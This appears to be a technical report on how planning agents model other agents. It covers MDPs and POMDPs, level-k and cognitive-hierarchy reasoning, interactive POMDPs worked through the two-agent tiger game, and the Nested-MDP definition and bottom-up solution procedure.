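# Nested models of other agents in interactive POMDPs: level-k reasoning, the Nested-MDP and its errors

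## What an agent must assume about others in order to plan

In the study of planning, an agent is anything that chooses actions to earn reward, such as a robot or a trading program. When several agents share an environment, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time, so the agent needs to predict their behaviour in order to plan. It can do this with a nested model, in which its model of the other agent contains a simpler model of itself, and so on down to a bottom level where the modelled agent is assumed to act randomly.

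*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) built this idea into a general framework, the interactive partially observable Markov decision process (I-POMDP), in which agents hold probabilities over the state of the world and over models of one another. Solving an I-POMDP takes a great deal of computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (Hoang and Low, 2013) proposed a less demanding hierarchy, the Nested-MDP, which predicts the other agent's behavior as if everyone could see the state. Both frameworks build on the theory of single-agent planning, and the Nested-MDP also draws on an economic model of how people guess what others will do.

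### States, policies and values

Two delivery robots, i and j, are at opposite ends of a passage too narrow for both. Robot i is the planning agent, and j is the other agent, whose behaviour i has to predict. At each step, each robot either goes or waits. If i goes while j waits, i gets through and earns 10. If both go, they jam, i loses 10, and both back out. Robot i loses 1 for each step it waits. If j goes while i waits, the passage is clear from then on, and i can cross for the same 10.

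A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a problem of this sort for one agent that sees the state. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a). In the passage example, the states are blocked, clear, and done (once i has crossed). The key assumption, according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017), is that T and R stay the same over time.

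A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on, with each step of delay multiplying a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

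$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V(s') \Big]$$

Value iteration solves the equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. In each state, the best policy takes the action that attains the maximum.

Robot i cannot do this yet. Its transitions and rewards depend on both actions, so the functions are really T(s, a_i, a_j, s′) and R(s, a_i, a_j), and somebody has to say what j does. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, write out the standard step. Given a policy π_j for the other agent, average over its actions:

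$$T^{\pi_j}(s,a_i,s') = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(s,a_j)\, T(s,a_i,a_j,s'), \qquad R^{\pi_j}(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_j} \pi_j(s,a_j)\, R(s,a_i,a_j)$$

Agent i then faces an ordinary MDP, whose solution is i's best response, the policy with the highest expected reward against π_j.

Let q be the probability that j goes while the passage is blocked, and V the value of that blocked state. For i, going is worth 10(1 − q) + q(−10 + 0.9V), and waiting is worth −1 + 0.9[10q + (1 − q)V]. Agent i should go if j always waits, which is worth 10, and wait if j always goes, which is worth 8. The better action changes from going to waiting when q is about one third. The plan therefore depends on q, which neither the layout of the passage nor i's own rewards determine.

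Robot j faces the same problem. The usual game-theoretic solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies each of which is a best response to the other. In the passage, both "i goes, j waits" and "i waits, j goes" are equilibria, and the theory does not determine which one to use. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi object to equilibria for this reason and because an equilibrium does not specify what to do if the other agent departs from it. They prefer to predict the other agent's actions from what is known about it and then choose the best response.

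### Planning on a belief

Now let the passage bend, so that i cannot see the far end. A sensor reports "occupied" or "empty" and is right 80 per cent of the time. This is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds a set of observations o and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to s′. The agent acts on a belief b, a probability distribution over states, and revises it after each step:

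$$b'(s') = \beta\, O(s',a,o) \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The constant β makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The belief sums up everything in the agent's past observations that matters for its choice, so the Bellman equation carries over with beliefs in the place of states:

$$V(b) = \max_{a} \Big[ \sum_s b(s) R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V(b') \Big]$$

Planning over beliefs is harder than planning over states because beliefs form a continuum, while the set of states is finite. Over an infinite horizon, the exact problem is undecidable in general, so nearly every practical method approximates the solution.

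Agent i's prediction of j's action also affects i's belief update, through T. Suppose i is certain that the passage is blocked, waits one step, and gets the report "empty". If i predicts that j goes half the time, the probability that the passage is clear is 0.5 before the report and 0.8 after it. If i predicts that j always waits, the probability is zero both before and after the same report, and i treats the report as a sensor error.

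### The other agent as noise

The simplest prediction is a coin flip, q = 0.5. With this prediction, waiting has the higher value, about 6.4, so i waits. If j has the same rewards and plans in the same way, j also waits, and the robots face each other forever, each losing 1 per step. The discounted total is −10, not the 6.4 that i calculated. Under the coin-flip model, the probability that j waits ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024, but i still predicts q = 0.5 after seeing this, because the prediction is part of T and nothing in an MDP revises T.

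Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi identify two drawbacks of including the other agent in the transition function. Evidence about the state becomes outdated faster, since the other agent may have changed the state after the observation. The agent also cannot improve its model of the other however long they interact, a defect that grows with the length of the plan. One can add a third drawback, which is that modeling j as a coin flip leaves out its preferences, so the model cannot predict how j would act if its load were urgent or if a jam carried no penalty for it.

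Counting j's past moves would break the stalemate in the passage, but the counts help only while j's habits stay the same. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting, though both would do better if they both cooperated. In their example, an agent learns the best reply to an opponent that defects three times in four. The opponent then switches to copying the agent's last move, and the learned reply is no longer the best.

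The alternative is to treat j as a planner. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the usual procedure. The planning agent, i, predicts j's action by simulating j's decision. That simulation requires j's prediction of i, which requires another simulation, and so on. The recursion stops at a depth chosen in advance, where a fixed distribution, often a uniform one, replaces further reasoning. The procedure then computes a best response at each level and passes it to the level above. It assumes that each agent considers itself the deeper reasoner and that the other agent chooses optimally given its beliefs.

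### Guessing two thirds of the average

The clearest illustration is a guessing game with no states. In the experiments reported in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), each person in a group of 15 to 18 named a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to p times the average won a prize. If p is two thirds, a player who expects random guesses expects an average of 50 and names 33. The best guess is 22 if everyone else names 33, 15 if they name 22, and 10 if they name 15. A player who reasons n steps ahead names 50 × pⁿ.

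The only equilibrium is for everyone to name zero. If anyone guesses higher, whoever named the largest number could improve their chances by naming a smaller one. But zero is a poor guess against real people. In Nagel's two-thirds sessions, nobody named zero in the first round, and the average guess was 36.73, which put the target, two-thirds of that average, near 24. To win, a player had to estimate how many steps of reasoning the others would take and then take about one more.

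This scheme is called level-k reasoning. In its strict form, players assume that everyone else reasons exactly one level below them. Nagel's definition is still in use, and *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) extends it from single guesses to whole strategies for repeated play.

Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, relax the strict assumption. In their model a player at step k faces a mixture of all the lower steps, from 0 to k − 1. If f(h) is the share of players in the population who do h steps, the step-k player assigns step h the weight

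$$g_k(h) = \frac{f(h)}{\sum_{l=0}^{k-1} f(l)}$$

so the player has the proportions among the lower steps right and overlooks everyone at step k or above. For f they use a Poisson distribution, which has a single parameter, the average number of steps. With that average at 1.5, a value they propose for general use, the two assumptions lead to quite different guesses:

| Steps of reasoning (random player = 0) | Strict level-k | Cognitive hierarchy |
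|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (on average) | 50 (on average) |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 |

Guesses in the strict version approach zero as players reason through more steps, but those in the mixed version level off because the mixture always includes random players. Camerer and colleagues concede that the strict version fits experimental data about as well as theirs. They object that players' beliefs in the strict version move further from the real population with each added step, while beliefs in the mixed version move closer to it.

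### Where the count starts

Economists call the random player level 0, as do Zhu and colleagues. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi give the number 0 to the next agent up, which solves a POMDP and treats the other agent's actions as noise. Level 0 in Hoang and Low's Nested-MDP is likewise the best response to an opponent that picks actions at random.

This report counts levels k upward from 0, where a level-0 agent plans for itself and treats others as random noise. Where a source calls the random player level 0, this report subtracts one from its levels. In the guessing game, 33 is the level-0 answer, 22 is level 1 and 15 is level 2, and the random player has no level.

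The shift changes more than the labels. In the cognitive hierarchy, the random player stays in the mixture at every level. Hoang and Low also mix all lower levels, but their level 0 already optimises, so the mixture above it doesn't include the random player. With equal weights on the lower levels, their default, a level-2 player of the guessing game would expect an average of 27.8 and name 18.5.

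In the passage, the level-0 robot waits, as computed above. A level-1 robot predicts that wait and goes. Under the strict assumption that the other robot is exactly one level lower, a level-2 robot predicts that the other will go, so it waits, and the choice continues to alternate with each level. Two robots of the same level therefore always make the same choice, so they either both wait or both go and jam. The alternation also makes it hard to infer a robot's level from its behaviour, since a level-2 robot waits just as a level-0 robot does. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) works through a bargaining game with the same defect, in which two further steps of reasoning bring a player back to the original proposal.

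Mixing levels raises a difficulty that does not appear in one-shot guessing. Suppose i is at level 2 and gives equal weight to a level-0 j, which waits, and a level-1 j, which goes. If i averages the two policies state by state, as Hoang and Low do, it again predicts that j is equally likely to wait or go, and the stalemate returns if j waits. If i instead assumes that j has one fixed level, it can learn that level by waiting one step. Either j has gone and the passage is clear, or j is at level 0 and i can go. This plan is worth 8, compared with 6.4 for the plan based on averaged policies. However, Zhu and colleagues point out that planning against a fixed but unknown level means solving a POMDP, since the level is a hidden part of the state. They approximate the solution by solving one MDP per level and taking a weighted average of the resulting action values.

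### What counts as a model

For Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, the core of a model of another agent j is a computable function from the observations j may have received to probabilities over j's actions. Some models are plain rules, such as one that gives every action the same probability. Others, which they call intentional, produce the probabilities by giving j beliefs and preferences and working out what a rational agent with those would do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting the intentional stance, and *Recursively modeling other agents for decision making* (2020), a review of such methods, uses the term in the same sense, as an abstraction that helps to explain or predict behaviour. An agent can use such a model without settling whether j is conscious or has anything like the beliefs in the model.

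### Three choices

The designer of a planner that uses nested models must decide how the lowest-level agent acts, whether to represent the other agent's beliefs, and how to set the other agent's level of reasoning.

Every higher level depends on the model chosen for the bottom level. If the noise in the passage example had j going one time in five instead of one time in two, the level-0 robot would go, the level-1 robot would wait, and under the strict assumption every higher level's decision would flip as well. Uniform noise is a convention, and Camerer and colleagues call their own use of it a placeholder. *Bounded Reasoning* (2026), a study of cyber defence, instead puts at the bottom an attacker that pursues its goals without any model of the defender.

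When j, like i, has only a noisy view of the state, j's actions depend on what it has observed, so i needs probabilities over j's possible beliefs, including j's beliefs about i. I-POMDPs track these nested beliefs. According to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), such recursive nesting is still the standard approach, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with depth. The Nested-MDP avoids this computation by assuming that j sees the state, which is harmless when j's sensors are good but may not be otherwise.

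A designer can assume the other agent is one level below the planner, spread probability over all lower levels, or have the planner infer the level from play. Inference seems best suited to an unfamiliar opponent, but knowing the level may not be enough to choose the right response. In the pursuit games of *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026), a controller trained to maximise reward switched among ready-made responses and frequently picked one that was not designed for the opponent's true level.

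## The tiger game, solved with nested beliefs

In the two-agent tiger game, agents i and j face the same two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At each step, an agent can open either door or listen. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, -100 for meeting the tiger, and -1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi adapted the game from a one-agent version to show how the I-POMDP works.

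Agent j's choice does not directly affect i's reward, so if j opens the door on the tiger, only j is penalized. But whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door for the next step, and the growls heard so far no longer indicate where it is. So i needs to know whether j is about to open a door. It cannot see j, but it can hear the doors creak. If i is listening when j opens a door, it hears a creak from that side with probability 0.9. If both agents listen, i hears silence with probability 0.9. In each case, the remaining 0.1 is split evenly between the two wrong signals.

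### Playing against noise

Let p be i's probability that the tiger is on the left. With one step left to play, opening the right-hand door is worth 10p − 100(1 − p) and listening is worth −1. The two are equal at p = 0.9, so i opens a door only when it is at least 90 per cent sure. At p = 0.5 it listens. One growl from the left moves p to 0.85, but opening would still lose 6.5 on average, so i would listen again. A second growl from the left moves p to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening is now worth 6.7.

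That calculation ignores j. A level-0 agent instead treats j's actions as noise, and in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's version, j opens each door with probability 0.1 at every step. Between the two growls, p then falls from 0.85 to 0.78, and the second growl raises it to 0.95 instead of 0.97. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2009) suggest uniform noise as an alternative, in which j opens a door with probability 2/3 at every step. The same two growls then raise p to 0.901, barely above the threshold.

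A creak means j has probably just opened a door, but the level-0 agent can't use this information. Its update averages the transition function and the observation function separately over j's actions. This makes a creak equally likely wherever the tiger is, so it cancels out of the belief, and the agent keeps counting growls as before.

### States that contain the other agent

An I-POMDP for agent i is a tuple ⟨IS_i, A, T_i, Ω_i, O_i, R_i⟩. As in a POMDP, Ω_i is the set of possible observations, and T_i, O_i and R_i give the transitions, observation probabilities and rewards, but these three depend on the joint actions in A. The POMDP's states are replaced by IS_i, the set of interactive states. Each interactive state is a pair (s, m_j) of a physical state and a model of the other agent, so i's belief is a joint probability distribution over physical states and models.

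Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi call a model subintentional if it is a plain rule. One example is fictitious play, which assumes that j draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution and estimates that distribution from experience. A more powerful example is a finite-state controller, a small machine that changes its state with each observation.

An intentional model is what game theorists call a type:

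$$\theta_j = \langle b_j, A, \Omega_j, T_j, O_j, R_j, OC_j \rangle$$

The first element, b_j, is j's belief. The last, OC_j, is j's optimality criterion, which specifies how j adds up rewards over time and how many steps ahead it plans. j's frame is everything in the type except the belief. In the tiger game, the frame includes j's 85 per cent hearing accuracy and the 100 it loses for opening the tiger's door. At level 0, j's belief is a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Given j's type, i can predict j's actions by solving j's planning problem. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that i knows j's frame and is unsure only of j's belief.

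Two further assumptions are that neither agent can directly observe the other's model or directly change it. If i wants j to believe something, i has to alter the environment in a way that j can observe.

Under this definition, the models contain one another without end. The finitely nested I-POMDP avoids this by building them from the bottom. Writing Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions over X and θ̂_j for j's frame, the construction is

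$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad \Theta_{j,0} = \{\langle b_{j,0}, \hat\theta_j\rangle : b_{j,0} \in \Delta(S)\}$$

$$IS_{i,1} = S \times \Theta_{j,0}, \quad \ldots, \quad IS_{i,l} = S \times \Theta_{j,l-1}$$

A level-0 type is an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and level-0 types, a level-2 agent has beliefs about the state and level-1 types, and so on. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz use this strict form. The original definition also lets an agent consider subintentional models and models from all lower levels, so it can express a cognitive hierarchy too.

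The beliefs quickly become hard to represent. At level 0, i's belief is one number. At level 1, it is a pair of curves, one for each tiger location, showing how likely each value of j's number is. At level 2, it is a distribution over such pairs, and since a curve can have any shape, no fixed list of numbers can describe them all. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz prove that a fully general belief at level 2 or above must leave some lower-level beliefs without a probability. A program therefore has to restrict the curves to some family or consider only a limited set of candidate beliefs.

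### Updating a belief about a belief

After i acts and receives an observation o_i, it has to revise its view of the tiger and its view of j. The update is

$$b_i'(s',\theta_j') = \beta \sum_{s,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j} \Pr(a_j \mid \theta_j)\, T_i(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, O_i(s',a_i,a_j,o_i) \sum_{o_j} O_j(s',a_i,a_j,o_j)\, \mathbf{1}\big[b_j' = SE(b_j,a_j,o_j)\big]$$

Here SE is j's own belief update. The bracket equals 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and the sum includes only types with the same frame as θ_j′. When beliefs form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum.

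The formula is easiest to read as a simulation. For each combination of tiger position and j's type that agent i considers possible, i solves that type's planning problem to get Pr(a_j | θ_j), which assigns equal probability to j's best actions and zero to the rest. The transition function T_i then moves the tiger if either agent has opened a door, and O_i weights the result by how well it fits what i just heard.

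The last sum is over the observations j might have heard. Agent i cannot observe what j heard, so for each possibility it computes the belief j would now hold and weights it by the probability of that observation. If j is at level 1 or higher, its update includes an update of its model of i, which may include an update of i's model of j. The recursion stops at level 0 with the ordinary POMDP update.

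Suppose i is at level 1 and knows that j starts with a belief of 0.5, as i does. At 0.5, j listens, so the tiger stays where it is. Agent j then hears a growl, and its belief moves to 0.85 or 0.15. Meanwhile, i also listens and hears a growl from the left and no creak.

| Tiger | j's probability for "left" | i's belief before its own observation | i's belief after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
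| left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Adding up the rows shows that i is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, just as it would be if it were alone. It also assigns a probability of about 0.75 to j having heard a growl from the left, although no signal has passed between them. Both agents' observations depend on where the tiger is, so evidence about the tiger is also evidence about what j believes.

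### What the model of j changes

Suppose both agents listen again, and i again hears a growl from the left and no creak. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that j plans only one step ahead at each turn. j still listens when its probability for "left" is 0.85 or 0.15, so i knows that the tiger has not moved, and i's probability for "left" rises to 0.97.

Agent j has now heard two growls. If both came from the left, its belief that the tiger is on the left is about 0.95, and it will open the right door. If both came from the right, that belief is about 0.05, and it will open the left door. If the growls came from different sides, it will listen. Given its own belief about the tiger, i predicts that j will open the right door with probability 0.70, open the left door with probability 0.04, and listen with probability 0.26. Under the noise model, j would still open each door with probability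 0.1.

To plan, i uses the Bellman equation for beliefs, now over interactive states. The expected immediate reward of an action averages R_i over j's predicted actions:

$$V(b_i) = \max_{a_i}\Big[\sum_{s,\theta_j} b_i(s,\theta_j) \sum_{a_j}\Pr(a_j\mid\theta_j)\,R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma\sum_{o_i}\Pr(o_i\mid a_i,b_i)\,V(b_i')\Big]$$

With two steps left and no discounting, i can open the right door at once or listen a third time and then decide. Working through the equation gives these values:

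| i's view of j | Open the right door now | Listen again, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| j does not exist | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| j is noise (level 0) | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| j is a level-0 planner (i at level 1) | 5.7 | −0.1 |

An agent alone should listen a third time, because the extra certainty is worth more than the penalty for listening. The level-0 agent also chooses to listen, by a narrow margin. The level-1 agent opens the door because it expects j to open a door in this step, after which knowing the tiger's old position will be useless. The level-0 agent expects 4.0 from listening again, but if j behaves as the level-1 agent expects, it gets −1.9 on average, because it keeps combining growls from before and after the tiger moved.

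Suppose the level-1 agent i listens anyway and hears a creak from the right. The probability that j has opened a door is now 0.98, so i's probability that the tiger is on the left drops from 0.97 to 0.51, before i takes the new growl into account. The creak also reveals j's belief, because an agent that has just opened a door knows nothing about the tiger's new position. Agent j is therefore back at 0.5 and will listen for the next two steps. During that time the tiger will stay put while i listens.

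The three-step plan that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed uses creaks in the same way. An agent with a fairly strong belief about the tiger's location may, after hearing a creak, end up opening the door it had thought dangerous. The growl that comes with the creak is already evidence about the tiger's new position, and one more growl from the same side is enough for the agent to open the opposite door.

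They also compared the value of an I-POMDP with that of a POMDP with noise, for an agent i that knows nothing about j's beliefs and so treats every value of j's number as equally likely. The two values are identical when there is one step to play. Agent j opens a door if its number is above 0.9 or below 0.1, which gives the probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 used for the noise. With two steps, the I-POMDP has a higher value because i can account for j acting differently on its last step than on the one before.

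With three steps the gap widens, because i now also gains from tracking j's belief. In the case the paper describes, i predicts after its first observation that j will listen with probability 0.966. Under the noise model, this probability is still 0.8. The noise model therefore overstates the risk that j will open a door, whereas it badly understated that risk in the example above. No fixed probability could be right in both cases, because the risk depends on what j has heard. Even with a good model of j, i does worse than an agent facing the tiger alone.

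Much of the theory of POMDPs carries over to I-POMDPs. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prove that value iteration for a finitely nested I-POMDP converges to a unique solution, and that each iteration multiplies the error by at most γ. The value function is still the maximum of a set of linear functions of the belief, so a planner can work with conditional plans instead of visiting every belief. A solution is therefore guaranteed to exist, but finding it can still take far too long.

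### The cost of each level

Suppose an agent considers M models of its opponent at each level. A level-1 agent i must solve M POMDPs to predict its opponent j, and then solve its own. A level-2 agent considers M level-1 models of j, each containing M level-0 models of i, so there are M² POMDPs at the bottom. At level l the total is 1 + M + M² + … + M^l, which is on the order of M^l. With ten models per level, a level-3 agent must solve 1,111 planning problems.

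Each of these is hard on its own. Solving a finite-horizon I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. With an infinite horizon, the problem is undecidable, as it is for POMDPs.

The number of models also grows as the game goes on. In the example above, i began with one possible belief for j, had two after one step and four after two, because each of j's possible observations creates a new branch. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz distinguish this growth over time, known as the curse of history, from the curse of dimensionality, which comes from the size of the belief itself. They also considered turning the whole problem into one large POMDP and using existing solvers, but the transition function would have to contain j's belief updates and the solutions to j's planning problems, and standard solvers are not built for that.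 They sampled j's possible beliefs instead.

Designers usually respond by keeping l small. *NestRL* (2026), a method for training AI systems to work with people, models the interaction as a finitely nested I-POMDP that goes no deeper than level 2. It learns a compressed representation of the beliefs instead of computing them. The Nested-MDP drops j's beliefs altogether.

### Why a finite level can always be outmodelled

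An agent at level l has beliefs only about models below level l. It gives an opponent at level l or above a prior probability of zero, which Bayesian updating can never raise. The agent therefore attributes whatever such an opponent does to the lower-level model that fits best.

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Agent i wins if the coins match and j wins if they differ. Suppose that i believes j shows heads slightly more often than tails. Then i always shows heads. A j that models i correctly shows tails and wins every round. If i reasons two levels further up, it predicts the tails and wins every round itself, until it meets a j that reasons one level above that. Each level beats the one it models and loses to the one that models it. (An opponent can also play to mislead a shallower reasoner, a more serious matter than merely predicting it.)

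Adding more levels does not solve the problem. If i's choice comes from a program that always finishes with an answer, j can run the same program and do the opposite. The only defence would be for i to model j's model of i in full, but then i's program must run j's, which must run i's, and neither finishes. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this limit to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference also makes a complete answer impossible.

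*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) avoids the regress, but its players must share a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output heads or tails, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be false. The oracle therefore answers heads or tails with equal probability, so the program also outputs each half the time, and the answers are consistent with its behaviour.

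With access to such an oracle, players can hold beliefs that give some probability to each other's actual strategies, including those that respond optimally to beliefs of the same kind. Earlier impossibility theorems had suggested that this could not work for any rich set of strategies. One of those theorems does not apply here because the strategies can randomise in ways that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. But a real program can only approximate the oracle, with no way to tell how close the approximation is, and all the players have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify, except perhaps for agents that share a culture or are parts of a single mind.

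*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same technique. Its idealised agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so their predictions of one another are consistent at every depth of nesting. Nobody can run these agents as specified, but designers can use them as a standard for comparison.

The limit on nesting depth matters more in some games than in others. In matching pennies, an agent whose opponent can predict it loses every round. In the tiger game, j gains nothing by making i's predictions fail, and if i underestimates j's depth, it loses reward only through its errors about the tiger's next move.

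### Best response or equilibrium

An I-POMDP agent chooses a best response to its prediction of j, which avoids the problems of multiple equilibria and of opponents who depart from them. Wyeth and colleagues give the example of rock, paper, scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose each option a third of the time. But a player who has noticed that the opponent usually picks rock should pick paper. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a player to follow any particular equilibrium when strategies are private.

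Best response also lets each agent plan on its own. In decentralised POMDPs, a related framework for teams, the agents share one reward function, and a central planner computes the joint plan, then gives each agent its part. An I-POMDP agent needs neither a shared reward function nor a central planner, and its interests may conflict with j's.

In *On the Difficulty of Achieving Equilibrium in Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006) proved that agents that best-respond to their beliefs come arbitrarily close to a subjective equilibrium in finite time if their initial beliefs are compatible with the truth. In a subjective equilibrium, each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs. They also found this process hard to demonstrate by computation, because suitable initial beliefs are hard to construct. Finite nesting makes this harder. When two level-1 agents play each other, each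 starts with the false belief that the other is at level 0.

The opposite objection is that finite levels are too shallow for competition. Krusniak, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* that I-POMDP methods are "fundamentally limited by reasoning at a finite order". They study chases between robots with narrow fields of view. In one, the evader does not know whether the pursuer starts to its east or its west. A good evader glances one way before it runs, and a good pursuer expects the glance. Each robot's plan depends on what the other may soon learn, so stopping the reasoning at some level can remove the behaviour that matters, and adding levels soon requires too much computation.

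Their planner computes an equilibrium instead. Every player tracks the same joint distribution over states and everything the players might have observed, and solves the same game from it. The distribution is the same for everyone because it doesn't depend on any player's private observations, so nobody needs beliefs about beliefs. In their tests, robots that planned this way did better than robots that ignored what they might later observe.

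The objection is strongest in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average payoff against any opponent, and a best response to a guess about the opponent can't guarantee as much. In matching pennies, for example, a player who randomises evenly wins half the rounds on average, however deeply the opponent reasons. However, Krusniak and colleagues consider only deterministic strategies, and matching pennies has no equilibrium in those.

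The method also brings back assumptions that the I-POMDP was designed to avoid. Every player's costs must be public, and all the players must arrive at the same equilibrium. If one departs from it, the shared distribution may no longer match the real situation. As a partial remedy, each robot adjusts a small share of its samples to fit what it has observed, which improves its estimate of the state but makes its model of the opponent less accurate. An I-POMDP agent does not face this trade-off because it does not assume that j shares its belief.

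## Two cars at an intersection, solved with a Nested-MDP

In the tiger game, most of i's computation goes into working out what j may have heard. Two drivers approaching an open intersection in daylight can both see where the cars are and how fast they are moving, so each only has to predict whether the other will stop.

*Intention-Aware Planning under Uncertainty for Interacting with Self-Interested, Boundedly Rational Agents* (Hoang and Low, 2012) introduced the Nested-MDP for settings like this, where every agent sees the state. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013), the long version of *Interactive POMDP Lite*, made the definition slightly more general and tested the Nested-MDP on a simulated intersection and a soccer game. It also used the Nested-MDP's predictions in a planner for agents that cannot see the state.

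### The definition

A Nested-MDP for agent i at level k is a tuple

$$M_i^k = \big\langle S, A_i, A_j, T, R_i, \{\pi_j^l\}_{l=0}^{k-1}, \gamma \big\rangle$$

S is the set of states, T the transition function, R_i agent i's reward function and γ the discount factor, as in an ordinary MDP, except that T and R_i depend on both agents' actions, drawn from A_i and A_j. The Nested-MDP adds a list of policies for j, one for each level below k, where π_j^l(s, a_j) is the probability that a level-l agent j takes action a_j in state s.

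Agent i does not know j's level, so it mixes these policies into one predicted strategy:

$$\hat\pi_j^k(s,a_j) = \begin{cases} \sum_{l=0}^{k-1} p(l)\, \pi_j^l(s,a_j) & \text{if } k > 0 \\[4pt] 1/|A_j| & \text{if } k = 0 \end{cases}$$

The weight p(l) is i's probability that j reasons at level l, and the weights add up to 1. The 2012 version gives all lower levels the same weight. The 2013 version lets the designer choose the weights and uses equal ones when there is no prior knowledge. At level 0 there are no lower levels to weight, and i assumes that j picks each action with equal probability.

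Once i has a prediction for j in every state, it can solve an ordinary MDP. With h + 1 steps left to plan, the Bellman equation is

$$V_i^{k,h+1}(s) = \max_{a_i} \sum_{a_j} \hat\pi_j^k(s,a_j)\, Q_i^{k,h+1}(s,a_i,a_j)$$

$$Q_i^{k,h+1}(s,a_i,a_j) = R_i(s,a_i,a_j) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a_i,a_j,s')\, V_i^{k,h}(s')$$

Here Q is the value of a pair of actions, and i averages it over j's predicted actions before choosing its own.

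The policies on the list come from the same equations with the agents' roles exchanged. Let Opt_j^l(s) be the set of actions that attain the maximum in state s when j solves its own Nested-MDP at level l. Then

$$\pi_j^l(s,a_j) = \begin{cases} 1/|Opt_j^l(s)| & \text{if } a_j \in Opt_j^l(s) \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The modelled j always takes the best action, choosing at random when several are equally good. The tuple contains only i's rewards, but i also needs j's rewards to compute j's policies.

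Strict level-k is the special case p(k − 1) = 1, which puts all the weight on the level just below. Level 1 has only one lower policy, so the strict and mixed versions can differ only from level 2 upward. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* notes that a best response to a distribution over levels can fall outside the strict hierarchy. In the guessing game, for example, the mixed level-2 answer of 18.5 lies between the strict answers of 22 and 15.

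Because i averages the policies separately in each state, it plans as though j drew a new level before every move. So i cannot learn j's level by watching, as a robot in the passage could by waiting one step, but it also never has to plan over beliefs about j.

### Solving it from level 0 upward

The definition refers downward from level k, but the computation starts at the bottom. Agent i carries out all of it before the first move, for both sides:

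1. At level 0, i replaces j's actions with uniform noise and solves the resulting MDP by value iteration. It stores the best action for each state, or all the best actions if there is a tie. This table is π_i^0. It then does the same from j's side, using j's rewards, to get π_j^0.
2. At level 1, i predicts j with π_j^0 and solves for π_i^1. From j's side, it predicts its own behaviour with π_i^0 and solves for π_j^1.
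3. At each further level l, it mixes the opposite side's tables from levels 0 to l − 1 and solves one MDP for each side.
4. At level k, it solves only its own MDP. During play it looks up the current state in π_i^k and takes the action stored there.

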